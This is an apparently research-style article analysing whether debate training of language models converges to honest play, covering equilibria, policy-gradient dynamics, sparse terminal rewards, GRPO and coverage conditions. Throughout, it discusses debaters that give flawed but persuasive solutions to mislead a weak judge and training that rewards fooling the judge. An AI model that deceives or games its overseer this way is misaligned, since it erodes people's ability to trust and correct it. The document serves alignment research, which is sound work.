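# Exploration and coverage assumptions in convergence arguments for debate training

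## Debate training and what a convergence argument has to show

Debate training is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, or two copies of one system, argue over an answer in front of a judge, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts each debater according to the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. Their central claim was that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies should lose to one that exposes lies, and training debaters to win should produce honest systems even on questions the judge could not settle alone.

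For debate training to work, honesty has to be the best strategy and training has to find it. Theorists have worked mostly on the first condition. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work analysed the game between the debaters and largely ignored the training, although a learner may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists.

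### A debate over one maths problem

Suppose two debaters are asked how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 6 or by 8. There are 150 multiples of 6 and 112 multiples of 8. The 37 multiples of 24 are in both lists, so the answer is 150 + 112 − 37 = 225. The proposer, which gives and defends an answer, instead subtracts the 18 multiples of 48, because 6 × 8 = 48, and gets 244. The critic, which attacks the answer, replies that 120 is a multiple of both 6 and 8 but not of 48, so the solution counts it twice. A judge too weak to solve the problem can still check this with three small divisions. A different critic might write only that the solution lacks rigour, which would leave the judge with little except tone on which to base a decision.

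Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran training of this form in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, under different prompts, on contest-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and judged each debate by voting eight times. The proposer's reward was the share r of votes in its favour and the critic's was 1 − r, so six votes out of eight for the proposer gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results of debate training, not to set rewards.

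A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets out. A rollout is one complete sampled episode, here a whole debate from question to verdict. The reward is terminal, meaning that it comes once, at the end, and does not show which sentence earned it. Under the honest strategy, the proposer gives the correct answer and supports it, and the critic points out real flaws without inventing any.

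### Best responses and equilibria

The game is zero-sum because one debater's gain is the other's loss. Rewards that add up to 1, as in the DeepMind training, have the same equilibria as rewards that add up to 0. A small table with invented numbers illustrates the consequences. Each entry is the proposer's average share of the judge's votes, and the critic gets the rest.

| | Critic names the real flaw, if there is one | Critic attacks in general terms |
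|---|---|---|
| Proposer gives a correct solution | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Proposer gives a flawed, persuasive solution | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. The proposer's best response to a critic that attacks everything in general terms is the flawed solution, which earns 0.9, but its best response to a critic that names real flaws is the correct solution. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Correct solutions and a flaw-naming critic form a Nash equilibrium because the proposer would drop from 0.8 to 0.1 by switching to flawed solutions, and the critic earns 0.2 with either policy.

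Flawed solutions together with general attacks do not form an equilibrium, because the critic could raise its reward from 0.1 to 0.9, though only by making a move it may never have tried. It therefore matters which alternative policies the definition of equilibrium covers. In an approximate global equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a small amount by switching to any available policy, including untried ones. In a local equilibrium, neither player can improve by slightly changing its own policy, but a very different policy might do better.

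In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a policy first, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses its policy with that response in mind. Which player leads can change the result completely. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a game in which a prover argues for a claim and a weaker verifier learns when to accept. If the verifier commits before seeing the problem and before the prover moves, the equilibria are exactly the reliable checking procedures. The prover's best policy if it commits first is to send uninformative messages.

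Stackelberg equilibria are also hard to train for, since the follower needs a good reply to every policy the leader might choose, including policies it has not yet encountered. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) relies on an equilibrium of this type. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a dominant-strategy equilibrium, where honest play is best whatever the opponent does, and reports that training for this is much more stable in practice. That seems plausible, because the best policy no longer depends on the opponent's. However, the critic still has to explore. In the table, naming the real flaw never earns the critic less than a general attack does, but training cannot reinforce naming the flaw if the critic never tries it.

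### How reward changes a policy

Developers mostly train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods. The model samples outputs, a judge or checker scores them, and an update makes the rewarded ones more likely. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, lay out the basic version, Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. After sampling an output z, it changes the model's parameters θ by

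θ ← θ + η · R(z) · ∇ log π(z)

where π(z) is the probability that the policy gives to z, R(z) is the reward, η is a small step size, and ∇ log π(z) is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the probability of z fastest. The sample fixes the direction and the reward fixes how far to go. An output that the model never samples adds no term to the sum. If the critic never writes anything like "this counts 120 twice", the 0.9 it would have earned appears nowhere in training.

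Training can still change the probability of an unsampled output. All outputs depend on the same parameters, so a reward for one specific critique may make other specific critiques more likely. Many implementations also subtract the average reward, so a poor output loses probability and the others, including unsampled ones, gain it. These effects can help a good deal, but neither depends on the reward the unsampled output would have received, so they may just as well favour a bad strategy.

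Sampling an output very rarely causes a milder version of the same problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) shows that REINFORCE updates high-probability tokens more strongly than low-probability ones, so a good but unlikely action may get too little reinforcement for the model to learn it. Davis and Recht note that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient makes progress. They also show that several popular algorithms all perform gradient ascent on some rescaling of the probability of a correct answer, which suggests that changing the algorithm would not solve the problem. Their analysis covers a single learner with right-or-wrong rewards, whereas in a debate the reward for the same solution also depends on what the critic currently does.

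### The four premises

A convergence argument for debate has to connect the game with the learning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, split the task into claims that one can regroup as four premises:

1. Honest play is an equilibrium, and every approximate global equilibrium is mostly honest.
2. Models of realistic size can play it.
3. Training samples the needed strategies often enough.
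4. The resulting rewards move the policy to that equilibrium and not to another resting point.

The equilibrium premise covers every equilibrium because a proof that some honest equilibrium exists would not rule out bad ones. In the game of Anil and colleagues, for example, a verifier that ignores the prover can be part of a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can set up a useful exchange alone. The premise also applies to whole policies, which fix how a model argues on all questions, so a policy can satisfy the definition of equilibrium while the model still plays some individual debates badly.

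The capacity premise fills a gap in the best-known theorem about debate. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, meaning every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. Trained networks don't, so later protocols are designed to limit the work an honest debater needs to do.

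The convergence premise is linked to the exploration premise because whether honesty earns one player more reward depends on what the other player samples. In the table, if the critic names real flaws in a share q of its debates, a flawed solution earns the proposer 0.9 − 0.8q on average, compared with 0.8 for a correct solution. When q is below one-eighth, flawed solutions earn more against that critic, so the reward pushes the proposer towards them. If q is zero or close to it, the proposer can settle on flawed solutions and the critic on general attacks, with steady rewards that look much like successful convergence.

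Enough sampling does not guarantee convergence. *GARIP* (2026) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, when a policy learns against itself by plain gradient updates, the latest policy circles the equilibrium without settling on it. A classical guarantee covers "no-regret" learners, whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When two of them play each other, the average of their strategies over time converges to a Nash equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) treats convergence of the latest policy as a further property that needs its own proof. This matters for debate because a developer would normally deploy the latest policy or one saved checkpoint, not an average over all of training.

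Irving and colleagues described how such a cycle might run in debate. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once there are no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them, and then one agent goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the table, the critic earns 0.2 against a correct solution whatever it does, so its reward does not maintain its skill at exposing flaws. Training may stop sampling a strategy it once sampled often, before that strategy is needed again. The exploration premise therefore has to hold throughout training, and it is not enough to show that the starting model sometimes produces an honest critique.

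### The precedent of Go

The expectation that debate training would find good play came largely from board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and started from random play. It learned by self-play, or games against itself, and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go. Irving and colleagues compared this to a debate. A novice cannot judge a single move by AlphaZero, but another copy can show a countermove, and so on until the end of the game, when the novice only has to compare the scores. They described AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge, and drew confidence from its success. Self-play also provides a curriculum, because each copy faces an opponent of about its own strength and the task gets harder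 as both improve.

They did not offer this as a proof, and they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should stably converge to optimal play. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), also warned that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements.

In the one machine experiment in "AI safety via debate", two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate in which both sides had named their digit in advance. This is evidence that honesty has the advantage under strong play, in a very simple setting. But it has no bearing on whether a learner would come to try honest play, because the experimenters assigned the honest role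 and the debaters did not learn. A search procedure chose their pixels by running 10,000 simulated continuations per move, with full access to the classifier.

In Go, a program can list every legal move, at most 361 placements and a pass, and a player that starts at random gives each of them some probability. Nobody can list the possible next arguments in a debate, and a language model starts with strong habits that may make the one useful critique extremely unlikely. Go's rules also determine the winner exactly, while a debate judge only estimates who was right, so a bad argument that the judge overrates earns the same reward as a good one. Wider exploration, which finds better ways to win at Go, may therefore also find better ways to mislead the judge in a debate.

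Even in a game with exact rules and a definite winner, self-play can leave serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Training these opponents took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat the opponents, which won by luring KataGo into blunders such as losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, so KataGo's training had stopped well short of one. Its enormous number of games against itself evidently included too few of the simple strategies that beat it. The core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained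 against the attack.

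## Rewards that arrive only with the judge's verdict

A debate can run to thousands of tokens over several turns, but each debater gets only one reward for all of it. When Kenton and colleagues let the proposer answer the critique, the rebuttal received the same reward as the proposer's original solution, whichever of the two had persuaded the judge. A policy-gradient update applies that reward to everything the debater wrote, so a critic that wins with one sharp objection and three empty ones becomes more likely to write all four.

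Over enough debates, a reward based only on the verdict still reinforces sharp objections more than empty ones. Sharp objections appear more often in won debates than in lost ones, while empty objections appear about equally in both, and the difference accumulates over many updates. Learning becomes difficult when winning honestly requires a chain of moves that the model hardly ever gets right together.

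### An honest line of six choices

For the solution that counted 120 twice, suppose an honest critic can win only by making six choices: doubt the right step, suspect double counting, look for a number that shows it, check that number correctly, present it so that the judge can verify it, and stick to it when the proposer objects. Making only five of them earns no reward. If the model makes each choice with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it makes all six with probability 0.3⁶, about 0.00073, or in about one debate in 1,370.

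The chance of missing the line in n debates is (1 − 0.00073)ⁿ. This is about 0.48 for a thousand debates, so nearly half of such runs would contain no example of the strategy that training is supposed to find. It takes about 4,100 debates to have a 95% chance of seeing the line at least once. A group of 16 rollouts on the same question has about a 1.2% chance of containing it.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio under a reward for the final outcome shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). For six steps at 0.3, that factor is 0.027. Averaging over N rollouts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so it again takes on the order of 1,370 rollouts for the signal to equal the noise. Two more steps at 0.3 would raise this to about 15,000.

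Treating the choices as independent is crude. If a model's reasoning raises the possibility of double counting, the model is probably much more likely to look for a number that shows it, so the honest line is more common than the product of the separate probabilities. Small increases in the probability of each choice also multiply. If each choice had probability 0.5, the line would appear once in 64 debates.

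### Groups with equal rewards

Many developers now train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which judges each rollout against others on the same prompt. The model samples a group of responses, and each response i gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

which replaces the raw reward in the update. If one rollout in a group of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the winner's advantage is about +3.9 and each loser's about −0.26. If all 16 lose, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the gradient is then exactly zero, which leaves only the penalty for drifting from a reference model, if the developer uses one. The same happens when all 16 win. In the six-choice example, 98.8% of groups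 contain no honest win and so contribute nothing towards it.

Other algorithms have a similar weakness. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the expected gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes whenever the model's rewards on it hardly vary, and that this also holds for PPO, an older standard method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair real software bugs. Nearly every group of attempts contained only failures. The engineers stabilized the run, but its average reward stayed flat and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs.

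One remedy is to discard such groups and sample others, as the algorithm DAPO does. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews this and several alternatives. Resampling keeps each update informative, but it does not make successes more common. In the example, the learner would need to draw about 86 groups of 16 to find one that contained the honest line.

Exact ties are less common in debate because the judge's votes are noisy. Suppose 16 critics all attack a flawed solution in general terms, and by luck some get no votes while others get one or two out of eight. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales these chance differences up to the same size as meaningful ones, so the update favours whatever phrases happened to draw the extra votes. A developer who monitors the share of groups with unequal rewards could therefore see plenty of apparent signal in a run that has never sampled a specific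 critique.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a count of groups to predict whether a run would learn a rare move. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle where a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle has changed and only another tool works. They set how rare the right move was at the start of reinforcement learning by controlling how often the training games showed a timely switch of tools. Before each run, they calculated how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when they expected about 35 such groups, one chance in ten when they expected about 10, and nine in ten when they expected about 80.

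Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. When the switch was too rare, training kept rewarding the familiar tool, which reduced the small probability the model had given the other tool by between a quarter and a half.

If the figure of 35 carried over to the six-choice example, the critic would need about 3,000 groups of 16, or 48,000 debates. There is no particular reason to expect it to, since it comes from one puzzle world and models of at most 85 million parameters. Two other encouraging findings seem more likely to transfer. First, with four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, close to the prediction of 15.1 from the count. Second, the successful runs learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one had failed.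 In one run the model never tried the right tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. If naming a specific flaw is a similarly general skill, successes on easy questions help with hard ones, and learning it depends on how often the critic succeeds with it across the whole training set.

### How long a rare strategy takes to grow

Even when successes appear, the probability of a rare strategy grows slowly at first. Suppose a policy plays honestly with probability p and dishonestly with probability 1 − p, where p is the sigmoid of a single parameter θ, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let Δ be the reward gap, the expected reward of honest play minus that of dishonest play. The policy's expected reward is the expected reward of dishonest play plus pΔ.

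The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p)Δ. Exact gradient ascent moves θ at this rate. The resulting change in p is the movement of θ multiplied by p(1 − p) once more:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²Δ

For small p this is roughly p²Δ. One factor of p is there because the policy rarely plays the honest strategy, so that strategy contributes little to the gradient. The other is there because a given change in θ barely moves a probability that is already near zero. Integrating from a small start p₀ to one-half gives a time of

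(1/Δ) · [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

which is of order 1/(p₀Δ). With p₀ = 0.00073 it comes to about 1,385/Δ, and about half of that time passes before p has even doubled.

Natural gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. This removes one factor of p(1 − p) and leaves dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ, which is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology. In that equation, a type spreads in proportion to its frequency and its advantage over the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives this correspondence for softmax policies, which generalise the sigmoid to many strategies. The time to reach one-half is now ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/Δ, or about 7.2/Δ.

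GRPO falls between the other two rules. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that, with a perfect judge, GRPO changes p at a rate proportional to p^(3/2)(1 − p)^(3/2). The table compares the three rules for a reward gap of 1, with time measured as the number of updates times the step size.

| Update rule | Growth while p is small | Time from 0.00073 to one-half |
|---|---|---|
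| Plain gradient | p² | 1,385 |
| GRPO with a perfect judge | p^(3/2) | 74 |
| Natural gradient (replicator) | p | 7.2 |

GRPO's advantage over the plain gradient depends on the judge. With a perfect judge, the rewards vary less as correct answers become rarer, so dividing by their standard deviation helps. If the judge instead accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of flawed ones, the standard deviation stays near 0.49 however rare the correct answers are. Growth then scales as p² again, and by the same formula the time rises to about 3,400.

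All these times also assume exact gradients, as if every update averaged over infinitely many debates. With sampled rewards, each of the three rules needs about 1/p₀ rollouts, here 1,370, to get its first success, and until then it has nothing to reinforce. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that in a one-step choice among fixed options, the plain sampled gradient eventually finds the best one with probability 1, but that the reward can stay on a plateau for a time of order 1/p₀. The natural gradient is faster, but with sampled rewards it may never reach the best policy. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that this risk exists for any method that learns only from its own samples and converges faster than at a rate of 1/t.

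### Slow gradients with more than two strategies

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that plain softmax policy gradient reaches the optimum when every choice in every situation has its own parameter. They could not give a rate, because the gradient becomes vanishingly small near a bad policy that is almost deterministic. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a rate for one-step choices. After t updates, the expected reward falls short of the best by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best strategy during training. If c is 0.00073, the bound is uninformative for the first 1.9 million updates. Training may actually take far less time, as it does with two strategies.

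A third strategy can make convergence considerably slower. Mei and colleagues use rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which in a debate could stand for a correct solution, a persuasive flawed one and a poor one. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the average reward is about 0.15, and both of the better solutions are far above it. Each one's parameter grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.0085 for the correct solution and 0.038 for the persuasive one. The persuasive solution therefore becomes dominant first, and the correct one then has an advantage of only 0.1 over it. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, found that the plain gradient needed over 7,000 updates to escape from this start. Swapping the probabilities of the correct and persuasive solutions leads to quick convergence,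 so the outcome depends heavily on which of these two rare solutions starts out slightly more likely.

Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to samples that are both surprising and better than average. With exact gradients, and in the limiting case where below-average samples get no weight, their bound on the escape time grows only logarithmically with the ratio between the starting probabilities. In their counterexample, situations share parameters, as they do in any language model, and the method can settle on a worse policy. In a test with a small neural network on handwritten digits, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than the plain gradient.

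When a policy makes several decisions in sequence, learning delays can compound. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The policy starts out uniform and the gradients are exact, so the delay does not come from sampling noise or a poor starting point. The policy cannot learn the best action in one situation until it has learned to act well in others along the chain. The time to learn each main situation is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the one two places before it. If one takes 1,000 updates, the one two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the one two places after that takes at least about 5.6 million. The chain is a worst case designed for the proof, and natural gradient methods avoid this growth when gradients are exact. But debate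 has a similar dependence, since an honest opening may earn no reward until the debater has learned to defend it.

### Rare successes and small advantages

So far, the honest argument has been rare but easy for the judge to recognise. The opposite also occurs. A critic may often name real flaws, but the judge recognises them so poorly that pointing them out wins only slightly more votes than making baseless criticisms.

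Suppose honest critiques earn Δ more on average and the reward for a single debate has standard deviation σ. The average over n honest critiques then has a standard error of σ/√n. If the average for empty attacks is already well known, the gap reaches two standard errors when n is about 4σ²/Δ². With σ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.05, that is 144 honest critiques, and halving the gap quadruples the number. With a gap of 0.8, one is enough. A success with probability p takes about 1/p debates to appear, while the number of samples needed to detect an advantage grows as 1/Δ². If a strategy is both rare and only slightly better, these factors multiply, so the six-choice line with a gap of 0.05 would need about 200,000 debates.

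The remedies also differ. Extra judge votes reduce noise, but they don't help if the critic never writes the critique that should be rewarded. Wider exploration can help with that, but only if the judge can tell good critiques from bad ones. Extra votes also average out only the judge's randomness, so if a judge consistently prefers a confident tone, a verdict based on eight votes will still reflect that preference.

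For a yes-or-no judge, Rad and colleagues measure the gap as J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, a positive J, however small, slows learning without changing the end result, while a negative J drives the policy to wrong answers. They artificially corrupted the rewards while training a model to write Python code, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar to the slow learning under a small J when they trained critics to persuade their judge of the right verdict. The critics improved slowly, and the researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy and too hard to persuade.

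### Which turn earned the verdict

The credit assignment problem arises when one verdict has to cover many turns. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), the last step often gets too much credit and the early decisions that mattered get too little.

The classical answer is a value function, a learned estimate of the probability of winning given everything so far. Suppose the estimate for a proposer is 0.6 after its solution, 0.2 after the critique and 0.5 after its rebuttal, and the proposer then loses. Training on the verdict alone would penalize the rebuttal, but the value function credits it with raising the estimate by 0.3. The learner gets these estimates from the verdicts by fitting the value at the last turn to the verdict, the value at the turn before to the value at the last turn, and so on back to the start. *Demonstration-Free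 Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves that under ideal conditions this backward fitting recovers the true probabilities of success.

*VETTA* (2026) learns one such estimate for whole turns and another for single tokens. Using this method, a small model solved 84.9% of puzzles in Sokoban (a box-pushing game) with sparse rewards and 80.7% with denser ones, so good credit assignment can make up for a lack of intermediate rewards. But credit assignment can't produce the first win, because a value function has no wins to learn from until the policy has won. In debate, the estimates also become outdated as the opponent's play changes, because the chance of winning from a given point depends on how the opponent currently plays.

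The two roles also need separate reward averages. If proposers usually earn 0.8 and critics 0.2, a shared average would make almost every proposer's text look good and almost every critic's look bad. *SPIRAL* (2025) and *MARSHAL* (2025), which train language models by self-play on games, therefore compare each player's reward only with rewards earned in the same role.

Kenton and colleagues get some credit assignment by picking a turn at random, keeping everything before it fixed, and generating several alternatives from there, so that differences in reward cannot come from earlier turns. This does not by itself make rare winning lines easier to find. Suppose the six choices were split into two critic turns of three each. After a good first turn, a group of 16 alternatives would have about a 35% chance of containing a win. But the critic writes such a first turn only 2.7% of the time, so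 the overall chance is about 1%, no better than starting from the beginning. Saving promising openings and returning to them would help a developer a lot, provided someone can tell which openings are promising.

With partial credit for each of the six choices, 88% of debates would contain at least one choice to reinforce. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested partial credit on one competition problem, which their model initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10%, and adding rewards for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92%. In a simpler task, where the model had to produce a certain film quotation, rewarding only exact success raised one model from 3.5% to 99.9%, while another that started at 0.5% reached only 10%. These results suggest that there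 is no single starting probability below which sparse rewards stop working.

The intermediate rewards in that experiment came from a model with access to the worked solution, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has one. Without one, the judge would have to score individual turns, and debaters could then be rewarded for turns that only look like progress. Intermediate rewards also change the game, so a proof about the original game's equilibria may no longer apply. Rewards based on changes in a value function's estimate are safer in this respect, because over a debate they add up to the verdict minus the starting estimate.

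Hints can also shorten the wait for a success. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) lets the model revise failed attempts with guidance, and shows that for a fixed number of rollouts, this finds successes more often if and only if a guided attempt is more likely to succeed than an unguided one. If a hint such as "check for double counting" raised the critic's chance of success to 5% per attempt, replacing 4 of 16 rollouts with guided ones would raise the chance of at least one success in the group from 1.2% to about 19%.

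A training set that mixes easy and hard questions can have a similar effect without hints. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that had to combine known operations in the right order and was rewarded only for the final result. For problems beyond a critical number of steps, the gradient at the start of training was exponentially small. When the training set also contained shorter problems, the model learned those first, which made slightly longer ones learnable. Large gaps in difficulty caused long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. In debate, questions get harder as the proposer learns to hide its errors, so a gap can open during training even if the training set had none at the start.

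## Coverage conditions for a single learner

Theorems about reinforcement learning usually handle rare strategies by assuming coverage, which means that the policy generating the data gives enough probability to the strategies worth learning. Theorists define coverage in several ways, which differ in strictness and in what they guarantee. The definitions below are for one learner whose rewards follow fixed rules, such as a critic that trains against a proposer and a judge that never change.

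### The coverage coefficient

Let π₀ be the starting model, π* the target policy, x a question and y a complete response. For a critic, x includes the proposer's solution. The coverage coefficient is

C = sup π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

with the supremum over all questions and responses. It is the largest factor by which the target policy makes any response more likely. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe C informally as the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before seeing a high reward by chance.

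The value of C depends heavily on the target π*. If π* always writes one particular critique word for word, C is extremely large, because π₀ spreads its probability over a vast number of wordings. A more useful target is π₀ restricted to its honest successes. If π₀ succeeds with probability p, each successful response is 1/p times as likely under this target as under π₀, so C = 1/p. For the six-choice critique, C is about 1,370.

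Foster and colleagues' target is the policy that maximises expected reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the learner's own responses. The optimal policy is π₀ multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward. C therefore never exceeds exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

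This penalty matters for very rare strategies. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reward is 1 for an honest critique and 0 for anything else. An honest critique with a starting probability of 0.00073 makes up 94% of the optimal policy's responses. If its starting probability is one in a million, it makes up only 2%, so even perfect training would leave it rare. Halving β would raise its share from 2% to 99.8%.

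Foster and colleagues prove that coverage limits how fast any algorithm can learn in their setting, where policies reweight π₀ using a fixed set of features of each response. With enough features and rewards scaled to a range of 1, an algorithm must draw at least on the order of C or e^(1/(2β)) samples, whichever is smaller, unless it requests rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class, not just from π₀.

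The proof uses a single question with one hidden good response. The learner can draw about C samples from π₀ to find the response, or it can guess a policy that favours the response, but with many features almost every guess is wrong.

A learner may need fewer rewards than samples. A method that submits whatever its current policy writes can need as many rewards as samples. SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, draws many responses from π₀ but, in its first phase, requests rewards only for prompt-response pairs whose features differ enough from those of pairs it has already scored. The number of rewards then depends on the number of features rather than on C, but the number of samples still grows in proportion to C. In debate training, a method like this could greatly reduce the number of calls to the judge.

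Exploring step by step can also reduce the number of samples needed. If the learner can restart from any partial response, and the value of a partial response is a linear function of its features, the relevant ratio is the one for a single step, which would be about 3.3 for each of the six choices. The linearity condition lets the learner recognise a promising half-finished critique, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a debate.

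### How often the ratio is large

C is a strict measure, because a single bad question can make it huge. Averaging the ratio over the target's own responses is milder, although a few extreme ratios can still dominate the average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often the ratio is large. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≥ N )

where x comes from the distribution of questions and y from the target policy. When the target is π₀ restricted to its successes, Cov_N is simply the share of questions on which π₀ succeeds with probability 1/N or less.

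The number N links the profile to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. With a perfect checker, best-of-N's success rate equals pass@N, the share of questions on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, best-of-N with on the order of N samples falls short of the target's success rate by Cov_N, up to constant factors. They note that the link between coverage and methods such as GRPO is less well understood.

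Suppose that the starting critic produces an honest argument with probability 0.2 on 98% of questions, and does so with probability one in a million on the other 2%. The measures below are calculated with the target restricted to honest arguments.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Success in one attempt (pass@1) | 19.6% |
| Pass@64 | 98.0% |
| Average log ratio (KL divergence from π₀) | 1.85 |
| Average ratio under the target | about 20,000 |
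| Coverage coefficient C | 1,000,000 |
| Cov_N for any N from 6 to 1,000,000 | 2% |

Pass@64 and the average log ratio both look healthy. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e), but here that bound only guarantees that Cov_256 is below 41%. C and the average ratio do indicate a problem, but not how many questions it affects. The profile shows that the gap affects 2% of questions and that extra samples will barely reduce it until there are hundreds of thousands per question.

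Training could then raise the overall success rate from 19.6% to 98% without narrowing the gap. In a run of a million questions with 16 rollouts each, the critic would write 320,000 critiques on the rare 2%, and the expected number of honest ones is 0.32. In most such runs, the critic would never receive a reward for an honest argument on these questions, so the errors would persist unless what it learned on the other questions transferred to these.

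The transfer from common questions to rare ones would have to be strong. Suppose training multiplies the odds of an honest argument by the same factor on every question. By the time the common questions reach 99.9%, that factor is about 4,000, and the rare arguments appear once in 250 rollouts, often enough to reinforce. If the rare questions get only half of the shift in log-odds, their factor is 63 and the arguments appear once in about 16,000 rollouts. Progress on the common questions also slows as more of their groups of rollouts contain only successes.

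Experiments disagree about how much transfer to expect. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, learning transferred to an obstacle where the model had never tried the right tool. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and found that reward raised a problem's solve rate only after the model had sampled a successful solution to it. Both studies are small. The puzzle obstacles all needed the same move, whereas physics problems differ in which principle applies, and debates probably include both kinds.

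Developers can measure pass@N directly only where they can check the answers. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can in general estimate the coverage profile, because it depends on the target's unknown probabilities. A developer would have to infer coverage on the questions debate is meant for from coverage on questions that people can check.

### Coverage of questions

The ratio π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) takes the question as given. A critic could have excellent coverage of arguments on every question in the training set and still meet a different mix of questions after deployment. If ν(x) is the probability of a question in deployment and μ(x) its probability in training, the ratio for a question and an argument together is

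[ν(x)/μ(x)] · [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

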